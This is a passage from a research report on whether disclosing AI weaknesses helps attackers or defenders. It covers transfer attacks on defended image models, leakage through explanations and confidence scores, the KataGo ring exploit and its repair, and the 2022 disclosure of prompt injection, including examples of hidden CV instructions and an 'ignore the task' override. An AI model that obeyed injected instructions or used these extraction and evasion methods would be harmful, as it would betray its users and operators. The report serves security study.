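The same reasoning applies to any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces "rock" will lose, but one who announces that she will choose each move a third of the time gives her opponent no advantage. Police at Los Angeles airport have used this idea to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), the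 software that planned them assumed that attackers would watch long enough to learn the odds, and it chose odds that would still work well against such attackers.

In the Stackelberg game that Fenaux and colleagues used, however, the defender has to commit to one model and cannot commit to a probability of using each model. The loss they measured therefore applies to a developer that reveals which model it is using. A developer that published a well-chosen policy of switching between models at random would lose nothing by publishing it.

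### What secrecy was worth in the real data

With real error rates in place of the invented ones, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and picture collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. It made no difference in the other seven. The results for the VNI-FGSM attack include an example of each.

| VNI-FGSM | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
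|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 85.6% | 15.7% | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 29.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model makes fewer errors than the undefended one whichever surrogate the attacker uses. If the surrogate is undefended, the defended model's error rate is 15.7%, compared with 85.6% for the undefended model. If the surrogate is defended, the rates are 29.5% and 29.8%. A sensible defender therefore always uses the defended model, and since the attacker can work that out, keeping the choice secret gains the defender nothing.

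On ImageNet, the undefended model makes slightly fewer errors than the defended one when the attacker uses a defended surrogate, so the defender gains by using the undefended model occasionally. The best plan is to use it for about 22% of pictures, which keeps the error rate at 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. If the attacker can see which model is in use, the defender has to use the defended model every time, which raises the error rate by 0.34 points to 36.41%.

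The harm from disclosure is far below the 15 points of the invented game because an undefended model does very badly when the attacker guesses right. The defender can therefore use one only rarely, which leaves the attacker little uncertainty. In the ImageNet game, the attacker would choose a defended surrogate about 95% of the time without being told anything. A real attacker could also switch between attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among all nine, the harm from disclosure fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and to zero on CIFAR-10.

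These increases in error rate from disclosure are also small compared with the effect of arbitrary choices in the experiment. Replacing one defended surrogate with another changed the average error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by up to 1.9 points, more than the largest increase from disclosure. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that attackers gain by matching their surrogate to the target than it is for any particular estimate of how much they gain from being told whether the target is defended.

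Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a defender could gain more by switching secretly among several defences. That would work only if an adversarial example that beats one defence usually fails against the others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight defences that clean a picture before passing it to a classifier. They made adversarial examples using a ninth defence of the same type, and these succeeded against the other eight 80.4% of the time on average. All the defences used the same classifier, which helped the attacker. Even so, a defender who switched secretly among those eight would have gained little.

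### When the attacker can make bigger changes

Both studies that found an advantage in matching allowed only very small changes to a picture. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) allowed changes of up to 16 on the 255-point scale and reached a different result on ImageNet. The figures below are the targets' error rates.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 67.1% | 51.9% |
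| Defended surrogate | 73.4% | 86.8% |

Here the attacker should use a defended surrogate whether or not the target is defended, so knowing which it is doesn't help him. If these figures held generally, keeping that secret wouldn't help the defender. The undefended model would even be the better choice, since its error rate against that surrogate is 73.4%, compared with 86.8% for the defended model. Awad and colleagues trained all their defended models with one quick form of adversarial training, so stronger defences might do better.

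Wang and colleagues also studied how the size of the change to a picture affects transfer. They limited changes to 4 and used two models of identical design, one defended and one not. At most 2.2% of the adversarial examples made on the undefended model fooled the defended one, and at most 6.4% of those made on the defended model fooled the undefended one. They warn that a change of 16 can damage a picture enough to confuse many models, even if those models share no particular weakness. The error harms the defender whatever its cause, but a person looking at the picture is more likely to notice a larger change. Hiding the defence is therefore most useful where people also look at the pictures, or where something else forces the attacker to keep changes small.

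### Finding out by probing

The Nash game assumes that the attacker learns nothing about the target before he attacks. Fenaux and colleagues justify this by arguing that companies can largely prevent probing if they limit the number of queries. But in the invented game, a few queries would usually be enough to tell whether the target is defended. Suppose the defender tosses the coin once and then keeps the same model. The attacker makes ten different pictures on an undefended surrogate and sends them to the target. He can expect about seven to succeed if the target is undefended and about two if it is defended. If he guesses "undefended" whenever five or more succeed, he will be right about 96% of the time.

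A defender can prevent this by tossing the coin again for every picture, since the attacker's probes then reveal only the odds. But an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep sending the same picture until it reaches the model he made it for.

Attackers can also use the target's answers to improve the attack, without first finding out whether the model is defended. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, combined several surrogates and adjusted the weight of each according to the target's answers. They fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service 91% of the time, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that starts with a picture made on a surrogate and refines it by querying the target. The attack needed 2,350 queries on average, down from 10,522 without the surrogate,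 but for half of the pictures it succeeded within 12. A query limit in the thousands would therefore not stop the attack on those pictures.

Such methods do much worse against strong defences, but matching the surrogates to the target still helps. Djilani and colleagues tested Cai and colleagues' method against one of the best-defended ImageNet models. It succeeded 1.3% of the time with undefended surrogates and 12.6% of the time once they added defended ones.

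Queries can reveal other hidden facts about a model. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues inferred a model's architecture and training method from its answers and used this to attack it more effectively. *DREAM* (2024) extends this approach to cases where the attacker does not have the target's training data. Some systems also return extra information during ordinary use, such as confidence scores for each answer, which can make probing easier.

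Knowing a model's network design or how it was trained may help an attacker more than knowing whether it has a defence. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors of faked faces and attacked each one using the others as surrogates, the models on which an attack is prepared. With one type of attack, using a surrogate with the same network design as the target raised the success rate by 22 points. With another type, using a surrogate that had the same general training before learning to detect fakes raised it by 21 points. Many developers build on a public model and say which one, and on this evidence, naming that model could help an attacker more than saying that the system is defended.

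An attacker who knew none of this and picked one surrogate blindly would have succeeded only 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the attack. Mamede and colleagues also pooled the surrogates that shared neither the target's design nor its full training data. For 64% of the pictures, at least one altered version in the pool fooled the target. This is an upper limit on an attacker's success, because each picture had at least 60 altered versions and an attacker would have to try them to find one that worked. Secrecy therefore protected these detectors only against attackers who could not make many attempts.

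### What the game leaves out

All of these experiments used models that classify images. Fenaux and colleagues hope that others will extend their analysis to other kinds of model and attack, and readers cannot assume that their percentages apply to chatbots. An attacker writing to a chatbot has no fixed limit on how much he can change his message, and he usually wants one particular harmful answer rather than just any mistake.

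Under the rules of the game, disclosure also cannot help the defender. A defender who could use a model openly could also use it in secret, so secrecy is always at least as good. By the yardstick from the start of this report, repair is zero, because nobody who learns about the defence can improve it. The game includes only the attacker and the defender, not customers or overseers.

The game also assumes that every picture is an attack. In the CIFAR-10 collection, undefended models mislabelled 6.0% of ordinary pictures and defended ones 12.3%. At those error rates, if the attacker uses VNI-FGSM and knows which model he faces, the defended model makes fewer mistakes in total only when more than about 10% of the pictures are attacks. An error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower that threshold. A customer who expects few attacks might still reasonably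 prefer the undefended model, but cannot make that choice if the developer hides which one it is selling.

Attackers in this game also never give up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a different game, in which searching for a flaw takes effort. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. If the defender spends enough, searching is not worth the effort and the attacker does not try. Spending that the attacker cannot see would not discourage him, so a developer with a strong defence may have a security reason to advertise it.

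Publishing the defended models themselves gives attackers better surrogates, and Djilani and colleagues found that none of the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences on RobustBench came with an analysis of that risk. But publishing them also allowed Fenaux and colleagues to discover that earlier tests had underestimated transfer attacks, which developers need to know before they rely on a defence.

If a developer privately tells a regulator which model it uses, and the regulator keeps the secret, the attacker knows no more than before, so the disclosure does no harm in the game. Customers choosing between products would still need either a public statement or a regulator they trust to check the defence for them.

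## Explanations and confidence scores as information for attackers

Developers can build an AI system to warn people about likely mistakes while it runs. For example, the port's trucks could show a remote operator the camera system's confidence score for whether the road is clear, and hand over the controls when the sun gets too low. Such warnings disclose weaknesses one decision at a time, and an attacker who can see or trigger them can also learn from them.

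### Why overseers want warnings and reasons

A *confidence score* is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. An operator can use it to check only the doubtful answers. A system can also *abstain*, giving no answer when its confidence is too low, or *defer*, passing the case to someone else, often a person. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where a model handles routine cases and specialists get the unusual scans.

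Explanations are meant to show what led to a decision. A *feature attribution* lists how much each piece of information raised or lowered the result. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome, such as the same loan application with a higher income.

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe how explanations help in security work. An analyst can take a warning about an intruder more seriously if the explanation points to many short connections with few successful logins, a pattern typical of a certain kind of attack. A developer can learn from an explanation that a malware detector relies on irrelevant details. In lending, the regulatory justification for notices that explain a refusal is that they help prevent discrimination, according to Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human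 Values in AI*. But explanations can be wrong. Bhusal and colleagues compared nine methods of producing them and found wide disagreement among the results about which information had mattered.

### Finding a secret threshold

An invented example shows how much each signal reveals. A bank lends to anyone with an income of at least €42,000 and keeps that figure secret. A fraudster wants to find the lowest income he can claim and still get a loan. He knows the threshold is between zero and €64,000, and he can apply under false names.

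If the bank answers only yes or no, he can use bisection, which means always testing the middle of the remaining range. The bank refuses an application at €32,000 and approves one at €48,000, so the threshold is between the two. Each further answer halves the range, and after seven applications in total he knows that the threshold is between €41,500 and €42,000.

Now suppose the bank gives every refused applicant a counterfactual income at most €500 above the threshold. The fraudster applies once, with an income of €30,000, and learns that the bank would have approved him at €42,300. The threshold must be between €41,800 and €42,300, so he has learned as much from one counterfactual as he would from seven yes-or-no answers.

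With confidence scores, an attacker could find the income cutoff for a loan in two applications. Suppose the bank lends when its model puts the chance of repayment at 50% or more, and it tells applicants the estimate, which is 23% at €30,000 and 69% at €50,000. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with income. In this example, it rises from about −1.2 to 0.8. A 50% chance corresponds to zero, which is three-fifths of the way along that range, so the cutoff is €42,000.

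Saving five or six applications hardly matters to a fraudster who can apply without limit, so withholding the counterfactual protects the bank mainly when each attempt is slow, expensive or likely to expose him. But the saving grows with the number of inputs. If the model adds up twenty inputs with fixed weights, the boundary between yes and no is a flat surface in twenty dimensions, and he needs twenty points to locate it. At seven answers per point, that takes 140 applications, against 20 with counterfactuals. One exact counterfactual is enough if it is the closest point on the boundary, because the straight line from the application to that point meets the boundary at a right angle and so shows how the boundary is tilted.

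### Spam scores in email headers

The email filter from the security company Proofpoint wrote its spam scores into hidden message headers. In March 2020, the public catalogue of flaws listed this as a weakness. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker could collect the scores, build a copy of the filter's model, and use the copy to write emails that would score better. The entry rates the flaw low severity, at 3.7 out of 10.

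Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much an attacker would gain. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes and did not use that score directly to block spam. Most of its customers also ran a second detection engine, which adapted to each recipient. These are a vendor's arguments about its own product, but neither document describes a real attack that used the scores.

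Customers used the header to see how the filter had scored their mail. Outsiders could also see it when they wrote to an address that didn't exist and the message bounced back with the header attached. Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops those bounces, so that outsiders no longer receive the scores that way but customers still can see them. It also gave customers the option of removing the header.

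### Three kinds of attack and five ways to get an explanation

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) surveyed 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations. Thirteen cover *model extraction*, in which the attacker builds a copy of a model. Nine cover *membership inference*, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Four cover *model inversion*, in which the attacker reconstructs private information about someone. One study covers two of these attacks.

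Researchers often call an attack "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside the model. Oksuz and colleagues object that this groups services that return only yes or no with services that return detailed explanations. They sort attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation, which also determines what could stop the attack.

| Where the explanation comes from | Example | Possible protection |
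|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A loan refusal with a counterfactual | Less detailed explanations, query limits |
| The attacker works it out | He builds a rough copy from the model's answers and analyses that | Protecting the ordinary answers as well |
| Another person's report | A customer's report leaks or a thief steals it | Encryption, access controls, early deletion |
| Inside access | Tools for training and debugging | Tighter limits on staff and auditors |
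| A published simplified model | Anyone can download it | Privacy tests before release |

**Copying a model.** A *gradient* shows how a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Milli and colleagues (2019) used gradients to copy a small network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. For larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten. An attack that uses gradients can still need millions of queries. One by Miura and colleagues (2024) needed 2.5 million, down from 20 million.

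Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) used counterfactuals to copy a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, although the attacker knew only the separate distribution of each input variable. Feature attributions helped Oksuz and colleagues copy simple models of tabular data in an earlier study, but attributions for single pixels did not help in copying an image model. An attacker can use a good copy to prepare transfer attacks on the original.

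**Identifying training data.** If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) guessed whether a record was in the training data from the distance between the record and its counterfactual. On one set of credit data, they identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on other data, they did little better than chance.

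**Reconstructing a person's details.** Suppose every €1,000 of income above the average adds two points to a credit score, and the average is €40,000. If a leaked explanation of a customer's score attributes −20 points to income, the customer earns €30,000. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that exact Shapley values, a common type of attribution, allow exact reconstruction of the inputs when the model is a linear regression. Commercial services generally return approximations, but Luo and colleagues (2022) still recovered private inputs from them on services run by Google and Microsoft, after using their own queries to learn how inputs and attributions were related. The attack works even if the victim's record isn't in the training data, so training methods that stop a model from memorising records don't prevent it.

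Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking such results on one scale. A copy that agrees with the original 93% of the time and a membership attack that scores 0.93 on a standard measure of accuracy pose different threats. Query counts are also hard to compare, because a service may run its model many times to produce a single explanation. Oksuz and colleagues would count only the difference between the same attack's results with and without the explanation as leakage. For example, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a strong membership attack that used explanations, but a version without them also beat most of the older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the attack's success.

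### Forcing a system to give up

An attacker may want a system to abstain. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied image classifiers that answer only when a checking program can prove that no small change to the picture would alter the result. They tampered with training pictures amounting to 1% of the data, so that a hidden pattern would later make the proof fail. The models still worked normally on ordinary pictures. On pictures with the pattern, the share of answers the program could prove safe fell by up to 95 percentage points.

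One of their examples is an app store that sends doubtful apps to human reviewers. If the store receives 10,000 apps a day and its detector abstains on 2% of them, the reviewers have 200 to check. If attackers raise that to 20%, the reviewers have 2,000, and honest developers wait longer for updates. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) therefore assumes that the burden of each handover depends on how busy the reviewers already are. Overloaded people may also make worse decisions. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work ignored how fatigue changes a reviewer's reliability.

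Attackers can also send cases to the wrong expert. Montreuil and colleagues tested a system that chose between a model and three simulated experts for each picture. Small changes to the pictures cut its accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. When the attacker knew which expert was weakest and steered pictures there, accuracy fell to 13.4%. A public description of which experts handle which cases well could therefore help an attacker. A defence kept accuracy at 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second, but lowered it from 72.8% to 67.0% on unaltered pictures.

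### Faking uncertainty

Sometimes the operator abuses the confidence score. A lender that wants to avoid certain customers can label them "uncertain" and send them through slow extra checks, so that regulators see fewer refusals. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that a lender could train its model to do this. They lowered a credit model's confidence for people under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for that group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

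An auditor with the confidence scores could compare them with the results. About 60% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 60% confidence should be right. In the credit test, confidence and accuracy differed by about 11 percentage points in the range where the lender had pushed its victims' scores. Hiding scores from everyone would protect dishonest lenders like this one along with honest ones.

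### What the defences cost honest users

Coarser scores may protect less than they seem to. If the bank in the example rounded its estimates to the nearest ten points, the fraudster would see 20% and 70% instead of 23% and 69%, and would put the threshold at about €42,400, only €400 too high. Replacing the numbers with "yes" and "no" would force him back to bisection, but it would also keep honest applicants from learning how narrowly they had missed.

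Language models raise the same problem. They write text in small pieces called tokens, and some services return probabilities for the most likely next tokens, typically no more than 20, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that these probabilities could help an outsider extract part of a commercial model. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that by March 2024 OpenAI had restricted how users could influence the probabilities it returned.

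Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much limits on scores hinder copying. They trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy. The copy gained 12% of the improvement from the top scores alone, 56% from the full set of scores, and 96% from the original's written solutions. Restricting the scores while letting users read the solutions therefore does little to prevent copying, and it deprives honest users of a way to spot doubtful answers. Hiding part of the text can also fail. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered step-by-step reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google conceal from users.

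Developers can also add noise to explanations or trim them. Oksuz and colleagues report that Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026) did this and reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But when Yan and colleagues (2023) altered explanations to hinder a copying attack, the attack's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A developer has to test a defence against each kind of attack and on every signal the system returns. Membership attacks still worked against one defence that disguised confidence scores, because the attackers could still read the explanations.

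Query limits work best against attacks that need thousands of attempts. An attack that needs only a few looks like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread a larger attack over many accounts. Strict limits can also hinder a loan applicant who wants to compare several ways to qualify, or a researcher who needs thousands of test cases to look for discrimination.

The remaining option is to give authenticated overseers more detail than the public gets. The bank could tell applicants only its decision and main reason, while a regulator sees exact scores and complete explanations. This blocks the easiest route for attackers, but the regulator then holds a collection of reports worth stealing, and applicants have less information to use in challenging a refusal.

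Rabanser and colleagues designed an audit that exposes less information for attackers to steal. The lender runs its model on the auditor's test cases and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The auditor learns whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is within an agreed limit, and nothing else about the model. At the speeds the researchers measured, 1,000 loan cases would take about seven minutes. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs, 1,000 pictures would take almost four days.

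The audit works only if the test cases include enough people from the group the lender is targeting. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since a model can be badly calibrated by accident. The audit also doesn't explain to a refused applicant what she would have to change to get the loan, because its proof is about the lender's scores in general.

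## The published weakness of the Go program KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In November 2022 researchers began publishing ways to beat it, with their code and records of the games. Other players copied the main method, and KataGo's developer tried to repair the program. Researchers then attacked the repaired versions and measured how often the attacks worked.

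In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, published the program in 2019. It learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure looks ahead through possible replies. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By 2022, KataGo was stronger than any human when it used a few hundred visits per move.

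### Training an opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against weak early versions and, whenever it was winning often enough, moved on to stronger versions and then to opponents that used more search. To look ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary had access to the network's output for any position but not to its internal numbers. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least that much access.

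The first adversary exploited a technicality. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. However, the rule also made KataGo lose in some positions where passing is the right move.

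The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. For a while it did so badly that they considered giving up. A team member recalled in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that they let the training continue because they had idle computers, and that the adversary started winning a few days later. The table shows how the adversary, using 600 visits per move, did against KataGo without the patch.

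| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is not a good Go player, and a novice on the research team beat it.

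### Groups that form a ring

The adversary wins by setting up a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who has played for a few months might spot the danger, and could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

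Wu suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea. He added that a notable case of this kind comes up only every few years in top professional play, so a simpler method is nearly always good enough and training does little to push the network toward a better one.

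Someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games will almost never encounter this failure, so they gain little from its disclosure. But an opponent who knows about it can cause it in almost every game.

### How people learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times described him as an American player one level below the top amateur ranking. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. He later beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

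Pelrine needed only records of the adversary's games and his own knowledge of Go to learn a method that had taken the adversary about a million training games to find. He was better placed than most readers because he was a strong player and worked with the people who had trained the adversary. But players outside the team also used the method successfully against KataGo and four other programs.

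People transferred the idea to other programs better than the adversary did. When Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An experienced player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, thought the adversary had memorised sequences that suited KataGo's habits and often blundered even after reaching a winning position. Human players in such positions usually closed off every escape. An explanation of why the attack works may therefore be more useful to a skilled attacker than finished code. If so, a developer who publishes the explanation but withholds the code may reduce use of the attack less than expected.

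### The developer's repair

The team gave Wu records of the adversary's games, and he confirmed the weakness himself. In mid-December 2022 he changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with a ring already on the board. He spent hours choosing positions by hand, including some that showed the same group with different numbers of empty points beside it. Publishing the weakness brought attackers, but it also led unpaid Go players online to find other kinds of ring. Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

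By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against the retrained KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then increased the adversary's training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them in a different part of the board.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, reported two attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network. One used rings and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other, the "gift attack", got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

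This time, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, four months before the paper appeared. Against the network of May 2024, the ring attack won 3% of games and the gift attack won none. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built larger rings and won 75% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

### Two more defences

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they took the 2022 version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary games against itself to preserve its general skill.

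The second defence tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. That might explain why it fails to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

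New adversaries beat all of these programs. The table gives the results with the defended program at 65,536 visits and compares the amount of compute used to train each side.

| Defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo with hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
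| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last adversary's training compute looks high relative to the transformer's because the transformer had little training and the total includes the older adversary from which the researchers started. All four adversaries captured rings, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. Self-play is another possible cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. The newer adversary also did better than the older one against the December version of KataGo, so the higher win rate in May 2024 does not show that KataGo had got worse.

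The defences made some attacks harder. One adversary, trained separately with 5% of the computing used for the nine-round program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine-round program was slightly weaker than the original at ordinary Go, but still far stronger than any human.

Pelrine tried to copy several of the new attacks by hand from the game records. He used the large ring attack to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, whereas the earlier ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search at all, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

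Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack they already had took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. If so, every attack reported to the developer is useful for training, even if it allows only a narrow repair.

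The KataGo project released two strong new networks in March and April 2026. Its announcements describe their strength and training but do not mention rings. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the 2026 networks would withstand an adversary trained to beat them.

### Would secrecy have worked better?

Publication clearly led to a repair, but the repair's effect depends on the attacker. Someone who reused the original adversary would have gone from winning nearly every game to winning almost none. With a newly trained adversary, an attacker's win rate would have fallen only from 97% to 75% at 4,096 visits. If harm is proportional to games lost, the repair removed only about 23% of the harm that this second attacker could do.

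It is harder to tell how long the weakness would have stayed hidden. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs were already known to have difficulty with rings, but that they learned this only after training their adversary, and that nobody had known an opponent could exploit rings consistently. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weakness. The researchers themselves nearly stopped too early to find it. This suggests that secrecy could have kept the weakness hidden for longer. However, at about the same time, a DeepMind team was training an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program. That attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits, apparently by a different method. With two teams already searching this way, one might well have found the ring weakness before long.

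Keeping a program's code private did not protect it from ring attacks. People used them to beat the open programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai, and also the private programs Golaxy and FineArt. An attacker could practise on KataGo and then use the same method against a program they had never been able to inspect. Wu's training positions repaired only KataGo.

These observations may not apply to systems that people have a reason to attack. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noted that people have little incentive to look for weaknesses in Go programs. The fact that the flaw went unreported for three years before 2022 is therefore poor evidence of how long a flaw would stay hidden in a system that protects money. The lack of reward probably also explains why few people used the attack after it was published, since a player gains little besides amusement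 from beating a program with a known trick.

Wu could also take his time. KataGo stayed available throughout the repair, and each failure in the meantime resulted only in a lost game. The port in the earlier example could not keep its trucks running for a year and a half while its engineers collected examples of what the cameras missed.

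## Prompt injection: a private report of a flaw nobody could fix

Wu could at least make each published attack on KataGo harder by training the program on it. In 2022 the American start-up Preamble reported a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3, called *prompt injection*, that no developer has fully fixed. A model with this flaw follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest.

### One stream of text

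A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve her for an interview. The model reads the line and may follow it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this example.

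The recruiter's software sends the model a single text, the instructions followed by the CV. The model predicts the next token from everything it has read, and nothing in its design separates commands from material to work on. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. Either measure makes the model less likely to obey commands the candidate has put in the CV, but it still might.

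Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and hoped for a similar solution. One version of GPT-3 already took instructions and input separately, but text in the input could still override the instructions. By April 2023, Willison thought such a solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were built.

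### The report to OpenAI

In early May 2022, Preamble's staff found while testing GPT-3 that one sentence could override the instructions they had given it. In one test, they asked the model to mark a list of sentences true or false, then added a request to ignore that task and mark a sentence about a banana as false, which the model did.

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day. According to an older version of the page, on 19 May it also suggested ways to reduce the risk. Preamble's chief executive writes in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that it kept the method private because the method was so simple and effective. Preamble also filed for patents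 on defences, so it may have had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

The flaw became widely known in mid-September. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate into French a text that contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating it. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September. Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The Decoder noted that the trick was easy to copy and needed no programming knowledge.

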